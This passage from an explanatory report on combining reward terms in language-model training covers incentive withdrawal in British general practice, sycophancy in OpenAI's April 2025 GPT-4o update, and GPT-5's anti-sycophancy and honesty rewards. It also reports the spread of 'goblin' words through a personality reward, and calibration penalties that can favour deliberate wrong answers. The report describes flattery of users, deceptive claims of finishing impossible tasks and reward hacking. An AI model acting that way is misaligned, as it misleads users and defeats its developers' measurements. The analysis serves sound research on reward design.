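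Three years after incentives were removed, recorded quality was a median of 12.8 points below trend on the 31 indicators that lost them, compared with 1.9 points below on those that had never had one. These figures aren't directly comparable because the two groups contain different indicators. Ho and colleagues also matched 14 sets of similar indicators that had results for both the introduction and the removal of an incentive. Recorded quality on these was 1.4 points above trend three years after the incentive began and 3.9 points below trend three years after it ended.

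Part of the fall was only in what doctors recorded. A doctor may still give advice about smoking but stop ticking the box once there is no payment for it. That explanation is weaker for laboratory tests, which leave a record anyway. Isles (2018), in *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care*, reports that the researchers saw declines in these tests too and took them as a sign that patients' actual care had changed.

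QOF removed its indicators for physical health checks for people with serious mental illness, and later brought them back. Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, found that checks of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use fell immediately when the indicators were removed and rose immediately when they returned, so years of payment hadn't made the checks a habit that lasted without it.

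The effect of removing an incentive may also depend on what replaces it. In the London borough of Tower Hamlets, practices could leave QOF without losing money and join a local scheme that encouraged more holistic care, and 29 of 36 did. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports a small but statistically significant drop in performance on the old indicators. The result covers only one year in one borough.

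These results complicate the usual advice to retire saturated terms, as Medicare does, or shrink them, as SA-MRPO does. In Britain, Ho and colleagues found no correlation between an indicator's starting score and how far it fell after withdrawal, so indicators with high scores fell about as much as those with low ones. Removing a saturated term also removes the penalty for later lapses.

### What competes inside a language model

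A language model doesn't get tired, so the cost function of a teacher or a doctor has no direct counterpart. But a response has limited space, and training can make one kind of response more likely only by making other kinds less likely. The covariance law describes the result. For an unrewarded quality $s$, the part of the formula that contains the quality's own weight disappears, which leaves

$$\Delta \bar s \approx \eta \sum_j w_j \,\text{Cov}(s, r_j)$$

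Nothing therefore offsets a conflict between an unrewarded quality and the rewarded terms. Suppose 80 percent of a model's answers stick to their sources, and the answers that invent something earn 0.125 points more on average because they contain more detail. Sticking to the sources then has a covariance of −0.02 with the reward, so training makes it rarer. Adding a term for it would reverse the predicted decline only if the term were worth more than 0.125 points. A smaller term would only slow the decline. The law can also fail to predict a decline, as it did with summaries and programs.

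### The language a model reasons in

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't depend on the language of the model's reasoning. When DeepSeek added a term to discourage mixing English and Chinese in the reasoning, performance fell slightly, which suggests that the mixing had helped the model a little.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested whether a model would stop reasoning in Greek if no term rewarded doing so. They began with a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that had been trained on examples. The original model never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was Greek, while the trained version did so for 98 percent of Greek questions. But it often left out the answer line requested in the prompt, and it sometimes put its answer in the reasoning section.

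They then trained four copies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. All four had the same prompts, prompt order and random seed, and only the reward differed. One copy had terms for a correct answer, the requested answer line and finishing within the length limit. Another also had a term for reasoning in the right language. A third had an added term for obeying explicit instructions about the language, such as a request to reason in English about a Greek question. The last copy got random rewards, to show what the training procedure does on its own.

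| Reward | Reasons in Greek | Correct | Answer line missing | Answer in the reasoning section | Obeys "reason in English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 98.0% | 73.7% | 24.1% | 3.5% | 44.8% |
| Random | 98.1% | 74.0% | 22.1% | 3.6% | 44.1% |
| Three terms | 98.2% | 77.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Plus reasoning language | 98.0% | 77.2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 45.9% |
| With language instructions | 98.3% | 77.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 53.9% |

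The model kept reasoning in Greek even though no term rewarded it for doing so. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had seen a risk that it would stop, because rewarding accuracy alone had destroyed language consistency in previous work on smaller models.

Two of their other measurements help explain why it didn't happen. Nearly all of the reasoning was already in Greek. If each response had a 98 percent chance of being in the right language, all eight would be for about 85 percent of prompts, so the reward could seldom favor one language over another. The reasoning language also made almost no difference to accuracy. When the researchers gave an earlier version of the model the same questions and changed only the language of its reasoning, the scores differed by 1.4 points, well within chance. Because the language varied little and barely affected accuracy, its covariance with the reward must have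 been close to zero.

The experiment used one model and one short run per reward, so it doesn't establish that a longer run would be safe. The copy trained with the added language term left out the answer line more often, 5.6 percent of the time instead of 2.5, which might be due to dilution or chance. The gain in accuracy could also be chance, since it is smaller than the 7.7 points by which three otherwise identical runs had differed at the earlier training stage.

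The model stopped putting answers in the reasoning section, although no reward term directly penalized that fault. A misplaced answer probably also leaves the required answer line missing, so the term for that line would have penalized both faults at once.

### When a rubric rewards saying more

Qualities that no term rewards can also get worse, as in the rubric experiment from the start of this report. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the reward was the share of a question's criteria that an answer met. After this training stage, the model's median answer had grown from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens, and the model failed criteria against hallucination (making things up) more often. The paper gives a figure of about 2 percent for these failures but doesn't make clear whether that is the increase or the new failure rate.

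The reward partly covered hallucination, because some of the training rubrics had criteria against it. But every rubric had at least seven criteria, and at least five of them required specific values from the document. If one criterion in seven forbids invention, a longer answer that breaks it but meets two more of the others still gains a seventh of a point. On questions whose rubrics had no such criterion, a harmless-looking invention did not lower the score.

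The same training also changed abilities that the rubrics didn't test:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before rubric training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | Understanding long documents | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | Competition math | 92.5 | 93.7 |
| SimpleQA | Recalling facts | 18.7 | 20.4 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 71.7 | 69.3 |
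| OJBench | Programming | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Abstract puzzles | 63.8 | 51.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder abstract puzzles | 18.6 | 9.2 |

The improvement on long-document questions isn't surprising, because they resemble the training task. The gains in science and math are harder to explain this way, and the paper doesn't explain the large losses on puzzles. Earlier training on examples had raised the first puzzle score from 47.4 to 63.8, and the rubric reward undid about three-quarters of that gain. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

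Whether a loss like this counts as harm depends on what the model is for. A company that wants answers about its own documents may not care about abstract puzzles, but it will care about invented facts, even if they are rare. The researchers found the increase in hallucination because some criteria happened to measure it, and they found the weaker puzzle scores because they ran benchmarks unrelated to the reward.

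## What happened when OpenAI added reward signals to its chat models?

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users even when this didn't serve them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The update's changes included a new reward term based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

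### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

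OpenAI describes its training only in general terms. It first trains a model to imitate good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The company often tests many small changes separately before combining them in one update.

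The April update combined the ratings term with fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses.

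This resembles the example of brevity and plain wording, where two additions together lowered accuracy although neither did so alone. But memory and fresher data aren't reward terms, so they could have changed the primary term's influence only indirectly, by changing the responses that the reward compared. OpenAI doesn't explain how that might have happened. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

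The use of ratings may not have been entirely new either. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from earlier the same week, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an existing part of how the company teaches its models, and attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". Both explanations can be right if OpenAI had previously given the ratings less weight or used them differently, but the company doesn't give those details.

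### How a weaker restraint could lead to flattery

OpenAI's diagnosis could mean that the new term diluted the primary one, that it rewarded flattery directly, or both. Dilution alone would be enough to explain the flattery if the model already flattered users after fine-tuning, so that reinforcement learning had to train the habit out.

Suppose 40 percent of responses are flattering at that stage, and training on the primary term would cut the odds of flattery to a tenth, leaving about 6 percent. With GRPO, an unrelated new term with the same variance reduces the advantage of candid responses over flattering ones by 29 percent, as in the earlier example with format. If the logarithm of the odds changes in proportion to that advantage, the same amount of training leaves 12 percent of responses flattering, although no term favors flattery. The table adds two cases in which the new term does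 favor it, ignoring dilution:

| Added term | Push toward candid responses, compared with no added term | Flattering responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6% |
| Unrelated to flattery | 71% | 12% |
| Favors flattery two-thirds as strongly as the primary term opposes it | 33% | 24% |
| Favors flattery twice as strongly as the primary term opposes it | −100% | 87% |

These numbers are invented, and the real update could have resembled any of the last three rows. OpenAI hasn't published the weights, named the algorithm, or reported separate tests of how much each change contributed to sycophancy. Dilution is therefore the company's diagnosis, not a measured result. Repeating the training without the ratings term would have shown how much that term mattered.

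### Why testing didn't stop the release

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test things like math, coding and chat. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users rather than harm to well-meaning users from a model that agrees too readily. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

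Employees also tested the model by talking to it, and some said its behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results with the old model's. The users seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one wasn't an independent check on a reward built from the same kind of ratings. If the model had learned to win approval by flattering people, the results would have looked like an improvement. OpenAI trusted the users' response over its testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

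OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to employees' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small changes from then on.

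### Should user ratings be a reward at all?

OpenAI planned to change how it collected and used user feedback, with heavy weight on users' long-term satisfaction, but it didn't promise to stop training on that feedback. Some critics thought this didn't fix the main fault, and wanted OpenAI to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only to evaluate models, never as a reward.

OpenAI argues that the ratings are worth keeping because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The critics' rule would give up that information during training, and it might not have prevented the April release, since a favorable evaluation by users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. But it would have reduced the pressure to exploit the ratings, because reinforcement learning can reward flattery at every update, while choosing between two finished models can do so only once.

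Sycophancy can also grow when no reward term measures approval. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers, and varied how often the suggestion in the prompt was right. When suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in tests after training. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or when training included no suggestions, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training.

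The questions had four options, so blind guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Copying a suggestion beats guessing only if suggestions are right more often than that, which fits the results. Copying may also have been much easier than arithmetic for such a small model. A stronger model would gain less from copying on these questions, but it could have the same incentive to copy on harder ones. Chatbot users are often right about their own work, so even a reward for correctness could teach a model to defer to them too much.

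### A reward against sycophancy

OpenAI later added a term for the behavior it had failed to measure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and made the score a reward signal in GPT-5's training. Soubki and colleagues suggest the same kind of remedy for any unwanted trait, in the form

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda s$$

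where $s$ is the amount of the trait in a response and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. OpenAI doesn't say what formula or weight it used.

On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, compared with 0.052 for the faster version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the reasoning version. In early A/B tests, the faster version was sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75 percent less often with paying users. The comparison was with a GPT-4o model still in use, not the update OpenAI had withdrawn.

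These are large improvements, but we can't attribute all of them to the new term. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5 trained without it. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the tests used the same scoring method as training. If they did, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer, and the measurements on real conversations could have the same problem.

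However, the faster version was more likely than GPT-4o to produce threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content when tested on difficult conversations. Both differences were statistically significant, though OpenAI judged the sexual content low in severity. No evidence connects these declines to the sycophancy term in particular, but the term's side effects are as hard to isolate as its benefits.

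OpenAI also rewarded the reasoning version for admitting when it couldn't complete a task. Training included programming jobs with insurmountable obstacles, broken tools and questions about missing images. Compared with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, GPT-5 was much less deceptive in tests of the same kinds of situation:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses to impossible programming tasks | 47% | 17% |
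| Deceptive responses when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions correctly declined (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The improvement was much smaller on the last test, a benchmark from outside researchers that covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. The two models differ in more than this reward, but the results suggest that the habit of admitting failure carried over only partly to new situations. The habit behind OpenAI's next well-documented problem carried over more easily.

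### A reward for being nerdy

After the sycophancy incident, OpenAI said it would let users choose among several default personalities, and it later offered one called "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI added a reward signal to encourage this style, and the signal also encouraged its models to mention goblins.

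OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins back to at least November 2025, when the company released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overly familiar with them, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Both words were still uncommon enough that OpenAI wasn't alarmed.

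Employees and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 a few months later. This time OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with this personality as without it.

The personality's prompt told the model to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward stood out for giving higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, or how the reward measured nerdiness.

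This comparison is a direct way to find the sign of a covariance. If a share $p$ of responses contains a word, and those responses score $u$ points more on average than the others, the covariance between the word and the reward is $p(1-p)u$. By the covariance law, one small training step changes the word's frequency by about

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\,u$$

where $\eta$ is again the step size. When a word is rare, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the frequency grows by a nearly constant percentage at each step. Suppose it starts at one response in a thousand, and each step raises the odds by 5 percent. After 20 steps the word appears in fewer than 3 responses in a thousand, but after 100 steps it appears in about 12 percent of them. Growth of this kind is easy to overlook at first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1.

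The other reward terms wouldn't have stopped the model from learning to use goblin metaphors. A correct explanation is still correct if it contains a harmless goblin metaphor, so a term for correctness would give it the same score with or without one. If OpenAI used a method like GRPO, even a slightly higher reward for goblin metaphors could have had a large effect.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

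OpenAI used the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But it found that over the course of training, the words became more frequent by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without that prompt.

This is compatible with the 78-fold difference between the two kinds of response. All prompts share the same parameters, so suppose training triples the odds of "goblin" everywhere. If the word initially appeared in 1 percent of Nerdy responses and 0.01 percent of others, it would afterward appear in about 3 percent and 0.03 percent, so it would still be about a hundred times as common with the Nerdy prompt. Responses without the Nerdy personality accounted for a third of all mentions despite their low rate, because they made up the great majority of ChatGPT's responses.

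The reward's effect could also pass from one model to the next through the data for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded responses contain "goblin" or a similar word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the responses it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
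5. Training on these examples makes the word still more likely.

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate everything in its examples, including features that had nothing to do with why someone chose those examples. Suppose reinforcement learning triples how often a model uses a word, and the next model, fine-tuned on the previous model's responses, starts at that higher rate. A word that began in 0.1 percent of responses would appear in 2.7 percent after three models. The growth would be slower if only some of the examples came from earlier models.

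When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as part of the same pattern, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows how to create such data deliberately. Researchers told a small model to act as a nerdy mentor and always include a goblin, had it answer 10,000 ordinary prompts, and kept only the responses that mentioned one. In one of these, a user asked for the time in Perth and the model offered "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". OpenAI never meant to select for goblins, but choosing responses that scored well on nerdiness could have had a similar but weaker effect.

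OpenAI's evidence that the words spread is stronger than its evidence about GPT-4o. It compared rewards for responses to the same problems, measured how often the words appeared with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found the words in the next model's data. But it doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward, so we don't know how much of the increase the reward caused.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

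OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions of goblins and gremlins then dropped in responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5.4, but this could have happened without any change to the model. If the users who had chosen Nerdy received ordinary responses instead, that alone would have cut "goblin" mentions by about two-thirds.

GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI removed the reward that favored them and filtered words for them from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. OpenAI doesn't say whether that training included the Nerdy reward. The habit therefore outlasted the personality that the reward was for, but it may not have outlasted the reward itself.

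There is still good reason to expect the second kind of persistence. In the formula above, removing the reward makes $u$ zero, so the word stops becoming more common, but nothing makes it rarer. British doctors recorded less care soon after payments for it ended, but each check had taken them time, and a model saves no time by giving up a word.

A KL penalty can help preserve the habit if it keeps the model close to a version that already has it. To make the word rarer, training has to discourage it, for example through a penalty for using the word or new examples without it. Filtering the old data makes the word rarer only in models that haven't yet learned from that data.

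OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5 talking about goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. The model was already trained, so the company added a line to the Codex prompt. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the line forbade talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the restriction.

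OpenAI's explanation identifies one reward that favored creature words but doesn't measure how much it contributed to the increase in their use. A full explanation would have to distinguish between what GPT-5.5 learned from examples and what it learned through reinforcement learning. Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures, might show whether any remaining rewards still favored creature words.

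### Different problems need different repairs

The ratings term seems to have weakened an existing restraint in GPT-4o's training, while the Nerdy reward introduced a habit that no other term opposed. A larger weight on the primary term might have prevented the sycophancy, but it would have done little about the goblins. Rewarding nerdiness only in correct answers wouldn't have helped much either, because correct answers could contain goblins too. OpenAI had to change the Nerdy reward or add a term to counter its side effect.

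The two problems also needed different tests. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, so it could have measured sycophancy in advance and checked how each proposed reward affected it. It had no similar reason to count mentions of goblins before the first complaints. A developer could compare the rewards for responses with and without each common word, but many words would score higher for legitimate reasons. For example, "therefore" may be more common in correct proofs. Someone would still have to decide which associations were harmless, as OpenAI did with the frogs.

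OpenAI undid the GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had a version with more balanced behavior. Mentions of goblins, however, had increased over several models and entered the training data for the next one, so restoring the previous model would have made them less frequent without eliminating them. They were easy to find once someone searched for the word. A slight tendency toward overconfidence could spread in the same way, but a word search would not reliably find it.

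## When can a term be added without disturbing the rest?

OpenAI traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward only after several models had picked up the habit. Some researchers try to rule out side effects in advance, either by giving the new term a form that can't change the best behavior or by restricting what the term can influence. Gating, for example, rewards brevity only when the answer is right. Other designs have mathematical guarantees, but every guarantee has a condition, and most of the guarantees describe the best possible model, which a real training run may never produce.

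### A bonus that cancels out

Tasks with many steps often give no reward until the end, so designers add bonuses for progress, but these can backfire. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that earned points for collecting items in a boat-racing game. It circled a small area and collected the same items over and over instead of finishing the race.

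Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number called its potential, $\Phi$, which estimates how promising the state is. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

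The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, but training for language models nearly always sets it to 1. Over a whole response, the bonuses then add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If the designer also sets the potential of every finished response to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the prompt alone. The added term then changes the reward of every response to a given prompt by the same amount, so the best response stays the same.

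Suppose a task has three steps, and the potential is the number of steps completed. A response that completes all three earns +1 three times and loses 3 when it ends. One that completes a step, undoes it and completes it again earns +1, −1 and +1, then loses 1 when it ends. Both responses total zero. In a lecture with the same title as the paper, Klassen (2016) describes a program that learned to ride a bicycle in circles because it gained a bonus for moving toward its goal and lost nothing for moving away. If the bonus had been based on a potential, each full circle would have earned nothing.

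The potential must be zero at the end. Otherwise, the first response would keep 3 points and the second 1, as with an ordinary auxiliary term. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on the potential in tasks of finite length.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of added bonus can change the best behavior in some tasks. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives two examples. A bonus added at every step can favor longer attempts, and even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempt scores best.

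Because of this guarantee, a potential can help a model learn an existing goal but can't add a new one. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on response length and notes that this potential doesn't reward short responses as such. A designer who wants shorter answers than the current reward favors has to use a different kind of term.

In GRPO's usual form, a potential-based bonus has no effect, because subtracting the group's average cancels it. It matters only when the algorithm credits individual steps. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several algorithms that estimate the value of each action, adding the bonus leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the starting estimates. The potential therefore acts like a first guess. A good guess speeds up learning, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from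 LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad one can slow it down without limit or steer the learner away from useful attempts. Two 500-step runs, one with the bonus and one without, can therefore produce different models even though the best possible model is the same for both.

It is less clear whether a designer may revise the potential during training. *Length Value Model* recommends keeping it fixed, while *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* keeps improving its potential and cites a proof that the guarantee still holds. The bonuses still cancel if the amount subtracted on leaving a state exactly equals the amount added on reaching it, so revisions are safe only if the program stores the earlier value.

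### A penalty for misplaced confidence

A correctness term treats a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike, so it gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer, and used the reward

$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is known as the Brier score.

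One might worry that a model would give answers it knows to be wrong, with zero confidence, to avoid the penalty. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence is therefore $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the answer most likely to be right still has the highest expected reward. If one answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and another has a 30 percent chance, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09.

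Other penalties that encourage honest confidence don't all have this property. A logarithmic penalty adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The best confidence is again $p$, but the expected reward becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.2$ this is 0.20 − 0.32 − 0.18 = −0.30. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, gets 0, which is a higher reward than an honest attempt gets.

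| Chance of being right | Expected reward, squared error | Expected reward, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt beats a deliberate error only if it has more than about a 65 percent chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues derive a general condition. Let $S(q, c)$ be the penalty and $\lambda$ the number of points for a right answer. More accurate answers always pay better if

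$$S(p, 1) - S(p, 0) \leq \lambda \quad \text{for every } p$$

The left side is the extra penalty an honest model receives when its answer is right instead of wrong. For the squared error, this is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic penalty, it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite $\lambda$ is enough. The guarantee for the squared error also depends on the weights. If a right answer scored only half a point, an honest attempt with a 20 percent chance of being right would average −0.06, and deliberate errors would again score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also derives conditions of this kind and notes that deliberate errors can include declining to answer, if the checker counts that as wrong.

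The squared-error reward also has a practical interpretation. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if its stated confidence is at least a threshold $t$. When the user acts, they gain $1-t$ if the answer is right and lose $t$ if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that averaging this user's result over all thresholds and doubling it gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

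### Does accuracy survive the confidence term?

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also trained the model on math. Calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

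| Training and test questions | Correctness only | With the confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% right, error 0.37 | 62.1% right, error 0.03 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% right, error 0.46 | 56.2% right, error 0.21 |
| Math | 72.9% right, error 0.26 | 72.7% right, error 0.10 |
| Trained on math, tested on five other datasets | 52.5% right, error 0.49 | 50.9% right, error 0.25 |

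Calibration improved a lot and accuracy changed little. Two other models trained on HotpotQA lost 0.4 and 0.9 points of accuracy on it. Each loss on the training task is small enough to be chance, but accuracy fell in all four cases.

The researchers also tested a reward that breaks their condition. In a simple prediction task, a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the squared error, its accuracy was 34.4 percent. But on HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty still got 59.5 percent right, so a reward can favor giving up without the model learning to do so within one run. When Damani and colleagues removed the correctness term and kept only the squared error, the model did learn to give up, producing empty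 or trivial answers with zero confidence.

A later test was less favorable. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on harder math and on programming. The last column shows their own method, which applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence:

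| Benchmark | Correctness only | With the confidence term | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 41.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 94.4% | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 32.0% | 26.7% | 31.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 27.8% | 24.8% | 28.3% |

Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a seven-point loss is about two problems. Still, accuracy fell by at least three points on all four hard benchmarks and on neither of the easy ones.

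Ma and colleagues explain the losses with a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict whenever a model is overconfident. But they hold accuracy fixed when they work out which changes improve calibration, and an overconfident model can also become better calibrated by getting more answers right. If we include this effect and measure calibration error as the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, the conflict disappears.

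Another possible explanation is how the reward is calculated. When two answers state the same confidence $q$, the right one scores $2q$ more than the wrong one. The gap is 1.8 points at 90 percent confidence but only 0.4 at 20 percent, whereas with a correctness term alone it is always 1. As a model learns to report lower confidence on hard problems, the gap between right and wrong answers to those problems shrinks.

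During training, a model can also learn only from the confidence values it writes, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model reports 95 percent every time, training has no lower value to reinforce, however well designed the penalty is.

### Setting a floor instead of a weight

A designer who cares mainly that accuracy doesn't fall can make that a requirement. Training then raises the main term, such as brevity, as far as it can while keeping average accuracy at or above a floor $d$. The usual method gives accuracy an adjustable weight, $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

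$$r = r_{\text{brief}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(d - \bar r_{\text{correct}})\right)$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ is the model's current accuracy and $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight changes. With a floor of 90 percent and an $\alpha$ of 5, the weight rises by 0.5 per update when accuracy is 80 percent and falls by 0.2 per update when accuracy is 94 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint.

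If any model can meet the floor, the best solution is the one with the highest main score among those that do. But the model gets no lasting credit for accuracy above the floor. If it starts at 95 percent and the floor is 90, the best solution may give up five points of accuracy for brevity. The floor also applies to an average, so individual answers can still fail, whereas the minimum that Medicare considered would have applied to every hospital.

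The designer still has to choose how much of one term to give up for another. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), loosening a limit on harmful content made a language model more helpful and less harmless. The multiplier rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell once the model complied, as intended.

The weight doesn't always settle easily. It keeps rising until accuracy reaches the floor, so it is highest just when the extra pressure is no longer needed. Accuracy can then overshoot, the weight drops, and accuracy falls below the floor again. Some methods reduce this oscillation by also responding to how quickly the violation, the shortfall below the floor, is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect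 immediately.

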